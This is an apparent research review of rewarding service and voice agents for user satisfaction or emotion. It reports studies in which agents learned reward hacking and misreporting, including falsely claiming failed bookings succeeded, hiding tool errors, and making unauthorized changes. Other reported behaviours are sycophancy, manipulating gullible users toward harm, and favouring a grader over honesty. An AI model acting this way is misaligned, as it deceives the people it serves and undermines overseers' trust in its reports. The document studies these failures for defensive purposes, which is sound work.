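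Satisfaction varies between single conversations for many reasons unrelated to success. In *GAUGE*, anxious customers and sceptical bargainers had the same success rate, 38%, but their average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Averaging over conversations removes such differences if every agent serves the same mix of customers.

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Who gave the rating | What they could see | Unit compared | Result |
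|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside readers | The customer's view of a written conversation | 150 conversations | 57.5% of satisfying conversations had failed, against 57.3% of all |
| Supervisor grader | The conversation, the goal and the tool calls | 25 agent averages | Rank correlation with success of 0.94 |
| Simulated users | The agent's reply, then the changes on the site | 800 failed tasks | 56% judged done, then 27% |
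| People who spoke with the agent | A live panel of completed actions | 7 model averages | Correlation with progress of 0.87 |

The right unit of comparison depends on how a company uses the score. A company choosing between finished versions of an agent compares their averages. Average satisfaction may identify a version that is plainly worse, but it is unreliable when versions are similar in quality and can favour one that is unusually good at pleasing people.

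Reinforcement learning scores single conversations by one agent, so the score has to distinguish that agent's successful attempts from its failed ones. The differences between agents that produced the 0.87 don't help with this. The closest evidence is the *GAUGE* sample, in which one model in several configurations produced the conversations, and human ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

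## Training experiments that reward an agent for the user's expressed emotion

Rewarding an agent for a user's good mood can make it complete fewer tasks. In the experiment closest to the refund call, training on a simulated user's emotions alone cut a booking agent's success rate from 54.7% to 49.0%. The same training did not lower a second model's success rate, and rewarding the first model for both emotion and success improved both. These agents worked in text. Researchers who trained a voice agent in 2026 rewarded the correct outcome and ignored the caller's mood.

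### A booking agent trained on the user's next emotion

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, describes LUSTER, a text agent that finds and books restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services. Before each reply, the agent labels the user's emotion, searches a database, and chooses an action and a manner such as "apologetic" or "enthusiastic". The researchers first trained it to imitate human operators in 8,438 written conversations, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

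For the emotion reward, the agent writes six alternative replies to the same message, and the simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for reply $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $m_i$ is the value of the user's next emotion, and $\bar m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the average and spread over the six replies. If all six produce the same emotion, the training software discards them. The reward looks only one message ahead, so a false assurance that pleased the user at once would earn full marks even if the user discovered the truth two messages later.

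A separate reward covers success. The agent loses a point for each turn, then gains 80 points if the conversation succeeds or loses 40 if it fails. To succeed, it must give the requested information, offer something that fits the user's requirements, and complete a booking if the user needs one. The researchers also counted concept errors, which are details the agent planned to mention but left out, or mentioned without planning to.

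They tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment in the table is the average of the user's emotion values, from −1 to +1.

| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: concept errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
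| Then emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Then success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

With the main model, Llama-3.2-3B, the emotion reward produced the pattern predicted by the two-policy example. The user's mood improved, but the agent's success rate fell by 5.7 percentage points and it made more concept errors. The standard error of the difference in success rate is about 1.3 points, so chance variation among the test conversations can't explain the fall. The researchers suggest that the agent can please the simulated user even when its reply contains invented or incomplete information. They did not examine this version's conversations in detail, so the extra failures could be hollow closures or ordinary mistakes.

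For the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, emotion-only training instead raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%, although concept errors rose here too. The gain is less than twice the standard error, so it is weaker evidence than the fall for Llama, but it shows that a reward for emotion need not reduce success. Phi started from a lower level and its sentiment rose by less, so it may have stayed in the early phase of training, when solving the problem is still one of the easier ways to please the user. The researchers hypothesize that emotion-only training is unstable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways.

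The simulated user is also a rough substitute for a person. The model that plays it predicts emotion with a macro-F1 of 52.1%, and it writes fuller requests than the people in the later human test, who typed as little as they could.

### Combining emotion with success

LUSTER's final version adds the two rewards together:

$$R = 0.1\,A + r,$$

where $r$ is the emotion reward and $A$ is an estimate of how much the reply improves the expected success reward. Success and failure differ by 120 points, so a reply that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points adds about $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 120 = 2.4$. The highest possible emotion reward among six replies is about 2.2. A reply that pleased the user but noticeably reduced the chance of success would therefore gain little or nothing overall.

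With both rewards, the Llama version reached 58.0% success and a sentiment of 0.352, both better than with imitation alone. Most of the gain in success came from the success reward, since the model reached 56.9% with that reward alone. The remaining 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. For Phi, adding the emotion reward to the success reward raised success by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered sentiment. These results are good evidence for including a success reward, but they don't show whether the emotion reward helps.

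A combined reward works this way only if its two parts come from different evidence. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, the simulated user gives one satisfaction score at the end, based on its final emotion and whether its issue was resolved. If the simulated user accepts a false assurance, both parts of the score rise. The paper's separate grades for meeting service standards could counter this only if the grader had the tool log.

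### People who used the combined agent

The Düsseldorf researchers also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to complete booking tasks with the agents. Of those who used the combined agent, 90.9% said it had met their request, compared with 87.8% for the version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning. Average sentiment after the conversation was 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05. With fewer than 100 valid ratings for each version, the difference in perceived success could easily be due to chance.

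Warm closings rose from about 10 conversations (10.2%) to 22 (22.2%). The test can't show whether the agent had completed the task correctly in those conversations, because success was judged only by users' perceptions. In a survey, users reported whether the agent had found what they wanted, provided all the information and given a reference number for any booking. They could see the reference number but couldn't check whether the booking details were right.

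The combined agent also asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of conversations, up from 53.1%, which suggests that it was not simply hurrying people off. It sometimes asked too many. After one user already had the information and had said thanks, the agent asked for a travel date, departure point and destination. The success reward may explain the extra questions, since the agent needs those details to make a booking. The two versions differed in their emotion labels and in both rewards, so the test can't isolate the effect of rewarding emotion.

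### Heart reactions and goodbyes

Meta ran a similar experiment with signals from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

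The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts during live tests (correlation 0.95). The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same weights on predicted helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

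| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score is another reward model's prediction of what trained annotators would prefer, so its fall doesn't measure how many people went without help. Both versions trained on hearts were also about half as likely as the first version to end a reply with a follow-up question.

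People often give a heart to close a conversation that has gone well, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, although the goodbye was probably not what had pleased the user. The chatbot could then raise its score by saying goodbye to people who had not finished. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

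A voice agent could learn the same habit from calls that ended well, since satisfied callers also tend to say goodbye. Meta's experiment doesn't show how often this would leave a problem unsolved. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where there is often no problem to solve. The experiment's reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which would be a more serious weakness in an agent that tells customers about their refunds.

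In Han and colleagues' experiment, each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so an early goodbye on the hearts prompts was not penalized for being unhelpful. They propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye could then still earn a reward when the user wanted to leave, but not in the middle of a request. They left this for future work.

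For a voice agent, the condition would have to be verified success. Suppose a solved problem earns 1 point, and a caller who also sounds satisfied earns $b$ more, but only if the problem is solved. With the figures from the two-policy example, the average rewards are

$$\text{candid: } 0.905 + 0.695\,b, \qquad \text{soothing: } 0.695 + 0.624\,b.$$

The candid policy now wins whatever the value of $b$. The subtler soothing policy, which solves 60% of hard calls, averages $0.845 + 0.752\,b$, so the candid policy beats it as long as $b$ is below about 1.05. If the company just added the two scores, it would have to keep the weight on satisfaction below 0.44 to get the same result. The condition allows a larger reward for courtesy, but the company still has to choose the weight carefully.

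### A simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for the user's mood at the end of each conversation. The agent offers emotional support and doesn't handle tasks such as bookings or refunds. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulates a user with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from the agent, the model reasons about how the reply made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

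The Tencent researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a test with similar simulated users rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Qwen's mathematics score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" and say that they help prevent reward hacking. They argue that each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning, that varied users make it harder to exploit any single preference, and that the agent did not succeed just by writing longer replies. But a language model still does the reasoning, nobody checks its conclusions against an outside fact, and the agent could use many tricks other than length. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, also played the users in the test, so a trick that worked on it would raise both the training reward and the test score.

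The training changed what the agent did as well as how it sounded. On a scale from −5 for offering solutions to +5 for offering empathy, the best version moved from −4.50 to +4.08. It gave more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. The researchers describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discourages. Discouraging them makes sense for someone who wants comfort, but a caller with a missing refund needs a solution. Some scenarios also reward agreement directly. In 66 of the 500, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault.

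Training with a stricter simulated user produced a worse agent. The stricter user accepted 33.1% of the agent's approaches instead of 52.4% and revealed less about its feelings. The best agent trained this way scored 66.4 on the original test instead of 79.2, and also did worse when tested on the stricter users, probably because a weak agent rarely earns enough reward from a strict user to learn what works. Making simulated callers more suspicious could therefore weaken training as well as discourage false assurances.

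### What later empathy training found

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested the RLVER agent with different language models as judges. On the test where it had originally scored 79.2, it scored between 46.5 and 65.0, depending on the judge, which was still much better than the untrained model. On a second test, EQ-Bench 3, the trained and untrained models scored within two points of each other under all three judges. On a third, EMPA, the trained agent did better than the untrained model under one judge and worse under the other two. Much of what the agent had learned apparently suited the kind of simulated user it had trained with.

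Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which writes new grading criteria at each turn to suit what the user seems to need. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology compared its replies with those of two earlier agents, without knowing which agent wrote which reply. They chose the new agent 51.5% of the time and the RLVER agent 24.6%. Their choices are better evidence than another language model's score, but they judged only the replies, not whether anyone's problem was solved.

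In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report reward hacking in a companion chatbot they trained. They rewarded replies that a language model judged to sound human. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that the model wrongly judged to sound human. When they trained their own judge model without showing it the earlier conversation, the chatbot wrote replies that sounded human but made little sense in context. They then trained judges that could see the context, and rewarded empathy only when a reply beat a reference answer.

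Zhang and colleagues also criticize the type of simulator used in RLVER, because one model both plays the user and scores the conversation. In their own tests, a separate model does the scoring, and the model playing the user is not given the criteria. This makes the user's replies less likely to drift towards whatever would score well, but it wouldn't help if both models treated the same false assurance as true.

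In addition to a final score, *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever happens later. The final score alone can't show which replies helped, so the added rewards make learning more efficient for emotional support. In a refund call, they would favour a false assurance, as LUSTER's emotion reward would.

Work on speech has mostly rewarded the agent's own tone. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares spoken versions of the same written reply and favours the one whose emotion is closest to that of a human recording. Because the words are identical, this reward can't favour a false statement over a true one. *EchoChat* also rewards empathetic content, so its training can change what the agent says.

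### A voice agent trained on checked outcomes

In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and the University of Illinois trained a voice agent without rewarding it for the caller's mood. They used customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and added a set of banking tasks. Two copies of the speech model Qwen3-Omni talked to each other. One played the caller and stayed fixed during training, while the other was the agent, which either spoke or called a tool at each step. The agent received a reward of 1 if it passed the benchmark's check of the outcome and 0 otherwise.

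The agent learned slowly from this reward alone because it failed so often. The researchers ran each task four times and compared the results, but in 84% of these groups of four, every run scored the same, usually zero, which left nothing to learn from. They then added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. Two failed runs could now score differently if one got further, and 99.6% of groups gave the agent something to learn from.

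The extra points are also a proxy, because ten successful but needless lookups would earn about as much as completing the task. The agent does not seem to have exploited this, since after training it completed many more tasks and used 5% less text per task.

The researchers then tested the agent on τ-Voice, the phone-call version of the benchmark, which has different simulated callers and phone-quality sound. Its overall success rate rose from 24% to 53%, with gains in airline tasks (24% to 62%), retail (45% to 73%) and telecom (4% to 24%). The test used the same tasks as training, though in new conversations, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

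Much of the improvement came from handling misheard details. Before training, the agent misheard a name, number or other detail in 32% of spoken runs, compared with 2% for the equivalent error in text. One wrong digit could make a lookup fail, and the agent often repeated the same failed lookup until it ran out of steps. After training, it recovered from mishearings in 62% of tasks on τ-Voice, up from 42%. It learned to ask callers to spell their names and to search by another detail when the first search failed, although it was not explicitly rewarded for either tactic.

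When callers insisted, the untrained agent also made changes that the rules didn't allow, then ended the call as if it had helped. Such a caller might well sound delighted, so a satisfaction reward could encourage the habit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives an example of how this could happen even without training. A service agent has a memory of past actions in which one option has an average satisfaction score of 98 out of 100 and no other scores above 45. In one entry, the reason given for choosing that option for a late package is that it is the quickest way to satisfy the user. In SpeechGym, an unauthorized change makes the final records wrong, and the agent loses the reward. After training, the share of τ-Voice tasks with such changes fell from 23% to 10%.

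The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a voice agent can improve a great deal with no reward for pleasing anyone. It can't show how much worse an agent trained on caller satisfaction would have done, because they didn't train one. They also didn't measure how satisfied the callers were.

### Cases that an outcome reward does not cover

An outcome reward doesn't favor honesty over false assurance when the agent can't solve the problem. In the refund call, if the payment system is working again, an agent that retries the refund earns the point and one that gives a false assurance doesn't. But if the system stays down all day, no reply can produce the refund, so an honest report and a false assurance both score 0. The designers would have to count a transfer or an accurate report as the correct outcome in that case, or penalize false claims separately, as Keeta's test does.

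A correct refusal causes a similar difficulty. When the rules forbid a refund, the database should often stay unchanged. It stays unchanged whether the agent explains the rule patiently or refuses curtly and hangs up, so both responses earn the same reward unless the task also requires the agent to say something specific. A measure of courtesy or satisfaction could distinguish them.

Outcome rewards can also encourage an agent to shift work to the caller. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer must change phone settings for some repairs, while the agent is responsible for others. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained an agent on these tasks with a simulated customer. Early gains in reward came largely from getting the customer to carry out repairs, which made the agent worse at learning to use its own tools. Unlike the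 simulated customer, a real caller may tire of following instructions and give up halfway through. The paper's modified training method shifted the agent back towards using its own tools.

For some calls, nobody can specify the correct final state in advance. A caller may want help choosing between two insurance policies, and the agent can pass a test of the final records and still give poor advice. Other calls concern faults that the records don't show, such as a bag missing from an order marked as delivered. For both kinds of call, a company still has to ask the customer.

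## Sycophancy learned from user and rater approval

Developers have long trained chatbots on people's opinions of their answers. One side effect is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Most research on sycophancy concerns agreement with a user's opinions, which differs considerably from falsely reporting a refund. But a 2024 experiment closely resembles the refund call. In it, a booking agent trained on simulated users' approval learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

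### How a reward model comes to favour agreement

Suppose the raters whose choices train a reward model compare two equally accurate replies. Reply $A$ agrees with the user's opinion and reply $B$ doesn't, and the raters choose $A$ 60% of the time. The standard formula for such choices is

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. To match the 60%, reply $A$ must score $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. Training usually also penalizes departures from the chatbot's original behaviour, with a strength $\beta$. If it finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by

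$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a mild preference among raters raises the odds of agreement about 58-fold, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 98% of the time. Raters who notice a mistake will mark it down, which counters the effect, but raters who can't check the facts can judge a reply only by how pleasant it is.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the problem. One test asks a quiz question alone, then again with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Another asks for comments on an argument or poem that the user claims to like or dislike. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), this early work showed that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and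 gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. It was still unclear how much of the tendency comes from that training and how much from pretraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same problem appeared in a public update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

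The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable replies. The company believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its assessment early, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs data.

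OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. A service company that compares two voice agents on customer ratings could make the same mistake.

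OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### A booking agent that learned to report success

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated approval in four settings, including booking flights, hotels, restaurants and events. In the booking setting, the user asks for a booking and supplies the details, and the agent calls a booking tool. The tool always returns an error, which the user can't see. The agent, a small open-weight model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), then replies.

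Another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the agent on these labels.

Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the agent mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the agent had largely learned not to mention errors, and in the most serious cases it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues plot how often this happened but do not state exact rates. In one conversation, a user wanted a restaurant table for an anniversary. The tool's error message included an instruction not to provide false information, but the agent said it had booked a table for two at 7:30 on a Friday evening.

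The trained agent also used two less direct tactics. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it asked for more details as if it had never called the tool. Both tactics leave the caller without a booking, and a transcript grader may see nothing false in either.

The hidden error makes this the closest match to the refund call in any training experiment, and it fits Lang and colleagues' theory of what happens when people judge an agent from only part of what it did. The case is also extreme, because the tool always failed and the agent could never earn approval by making a real booking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and aim to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. The rating also came during the conversation, before a simulated user could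 discover that there was no table.

Problematic behaviour also rose in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An agent trained only to advise users about risky choices went on to lie consistently about bookings. A company could therefore train an agent on approval in very different conversations and find that it gives false assurances about refunds. However, all of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the experiments used real customers.

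### When only 2% of users reward bad behaviour

In the booking setting, every user was equally unable to see the error. Williams and colleagues used a therapy chatbot to test what happens when only a few users can be misled. Some simulated users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when gullible or dependent users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly.

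In follow-up tests, half of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could learn to single them out even if their profiles differed from the others only in a preference for red over blue. When profiles and first messages gave no clue, it had to tell users apart from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of the users who rewarded such behavior and 20% of the others.

A voice agent might similarly learn to recognize callers who rarely question an assurance, perhaps by how hesitantly they speak, though nobody has tested this on service calls. The 2% result also suggests that training can teach an agent to respond badly to failures even when they are uncommon. If a payment system broke down on one call in fifty, a large set of training calls would still include many examples.

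### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when safety data made up to 75% of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove problematic ones before training. For bookings, its prompt included the tool's error message and explained that the user couldn't see the message and that hiding an error was deception. The filter stopped the agent from learning to falsely claim success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the agent trained with the filter didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying.

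A similar filter on refund calls might remove every false "that's all taken care of" but leave an agent that persuades callers they don't need the refund. In a simulated case, a test of the final records would still catch this because the required refund would be missing. On live calls it would be harder to spot, because a caller who was talked out of a refund looks much like one who changed their mind.

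Standard sycophancy tests did not detect the problem either. In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues report that the booking agent scored 0.14 and 0.31 on two of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with added safety data improved on both tests, to 0.06 and 0.24, although the safety data did little to reduce its harmful encouragement.

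### How often agents report false success anyway

Agents sometimes falsely report success even when no experiment has rewarded them for it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a result in at most 1.2% of cases after an explicit server error or timeout, but in up to 46.5% when the tool reported success and returned no usable value. The tool in the booking experiment gave an explicit error, so training taught the agent to lie in a situation that ordinary agents usually handle honestly.

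An agent's instructions can also lead it to claim success falsely. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), models that could see a failure almost never claimed success under neutral prompts, but they did so 85.0% of the time in forced-choice scenarios. A company that finds false assurances in its calls should therefore check what the agent's prompt requires before blaming the reward.

Some false assurances leave no error in the log. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gave models a tool for saving users' preferences. In 10.4% of responses, the model said it had saved a preference when it had never called the tool. A search for error messages would miss these cases, so a check must also look for a tool call that matches each assurance.

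Agents may be much less likely to falsely claim success when customers can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated user can check the result independently. Across the study's conversations, the rate was around 30–35% for two Anthropic models and higher for the other model families. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

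### Ratings given before and after the outcome

If people approve of false assurances because they don't yet know the outcome, developers could ask for their ratings after they know it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a quicker version, in which a simulator shows raters a likely outcome before they give a score.

They define two values for a conversation. The *foresight value* is the benefit that the person expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends:

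$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot\,|\,z)}\,[\,U(s,z)\,].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is their belief about the world, and $U$ is the benefit that would follow from their later actions. The *hindsight value* replaces the person's belief with a model of the world, $P^W$, that the agent's words can't influence:

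$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[\,U(s,z)\,].$$

In the refund call, the false assurance makes the caller believe money is on its way, so the foresight value is high. The hindsight value is low because the payment system never sent the money. An agent can raise the foresight value by changing what the caller believes, but it has to change what happens to raise the hindsight value.

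#### Simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it. Customers who bought nothing scored 0 for real benefit, and those who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

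In one version, customers rated the chatbot as soon as they had decided what to buy. During training, their satisfaction rose to 0.97 and their real benefit fell to −0.71, both on scales from −1 to 1. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

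In another version, customers gave their ratings after learning whether the product met their requirement. Training on these ratings gave a satisfaction score of 0.41 and a real benefit of 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model, rather than a much larger model, simulated the outcomes.

#### The human study

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with help from chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

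| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance with about 100 people for each chatbot. A company that asked customers only at the end of the conversation would therefore have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served them much better. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the real benefit.

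This is strong evidence for service calls in one respect, because real people gave high ratings to a chatbot that had misled them about facts they couldn't see. But the chatbot only gave advice, and the participants chose from set questions and read prepared answers. They also didn't risk their own money, and someone waiting for a real refund might ask harder questions.

A service company can check the payment log for a refund instead of simulating an outcome. Simulated outcomes would be more useful for advice whose results may take years to appear, such as which of two insurance policies to choose.

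The length of the delay matters as well. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the resulting comparison of two agents can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The limit shrinks as $N$ grows. A customer who checks a bank account the next day sees too little to judge a refund that takes two weeks.

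### Models that side with the grader

A better grader changes what earns a reward, but the model may still learn to put what the grader rewards above what anyone else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, teaching some that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others the reverse.

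Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

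If an agent like this worked out that its score depended on the caller's tone, it might mislead callers about problems that never came up in training, because it wouldn't need to learn in each situation that false assurances help its score. The 9% figure is more encouraging, because it suggests the same model would mostly be honest if it believed its grader checked for honesty.

The result comes from coding tasks and an unfinished model, so it may not apply to voice agents on sale today. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may think about graders during tasks with tools but simply try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat. A refund call involves both tool use and conversation.

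### Emotion, warmth and speech

Voice agents increasingly receive an estimate of the caller's emotion along with the words. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a user's mood makes models less candid. The researchers used online posts in which people described their own behaviour and asked whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first judged each post as a story about someone else, then replied to it as if the user had sent it.

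Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of critical judgments disappeared when the model spoke to the user directly. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. Llama 3.3, which had the 46.3% rate, went from approval to criticism in only 4.0% of the cases it had first approved. Information about the user's mood widened the gap for most models, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

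The models often avoided giving a judgment rather than openly approving. A phone agent might likewise comfort a distressed caller without clearly saying that the refund had failed. But the study used text and moral judgments, on which people reasonably differ, whereas a payment error is a matter of fact. The results are a reason to test voice agents with upset callers, but they don't show how those agents would behave.

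Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ibrahim and others (2026) that tested models on factual questions. When users expressed feelings such as sadness, models became less accurate and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Training the models to be warm made this worse. Companies that make an agent friendlier should therefore recheck its accuracy.

In speech, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, tested sycophancy with 4,319 audio questions about sounds, music, arithmetic and moral problems. A model answered each question once, then the user challenged the answer or suggested another. In one variant, the user instead built a suggested answer into the original request. The researchers used two measures:

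$$\text{MSS} = \frac{\text{correct answers that changed}}{\text{answers correct at first}}, \qquad \text{CRS} = \frac{\text{wrong answers put right}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}.$$

A good model has a low MSS, meaning it resists misleading remarks, and a high CRS, meaning it accepts valid corrections. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect MSS but fail on CRS. MSS also counts random changes of answer, so Yao and colleagues checked whether the new answers matched the user's suggestion. In 14 of 18 comparisons, more than 60% of them did.

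Suggestions built into the request had the largest average effect, while a simple "Are you sure?" usually had a milder one. A caller can easily make such a suggestion by accident, for example by asking about "the refund you approved last week" when nobody approved one. A voice agent that accepts the premise may promise money that the company doesn't owe. The study didn't vary the user's emotion or give the models records to consult, so it shows that listening models can be sycophantic but not how they would handle a customer's account.

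### Agreeing with callers and misinforming them

The same reward can produce both sycophancy and hollow closure, but they mislead people differently. A sycophantic model usually endorses something the user already believes or wants to hear about themselves. In a hollow closure, the agent can create a false belief about its own actions. In the refund call, the caller had no opinion about the payment until the agent said it was taken care of.

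This is probably why the usual sycophancy tests miss false assurances. They change the user's stated opinion and check whether the model's answer follows, but an agent that lies about a booking may do so whatever the user thinks. The booking agent's unchanged scores fit this explanation. So does a result from Liang and colleagues, whose model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, barely worse than the original model's 0.685.

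Someone who wants an honest opinion from a chatbot can hide their own view, for instance by describing their own behaviour as a stranger's. But asking neutrally whether a refund went through doesn't help a caller, because only the payment system or its log can show that the agent's answer is false.

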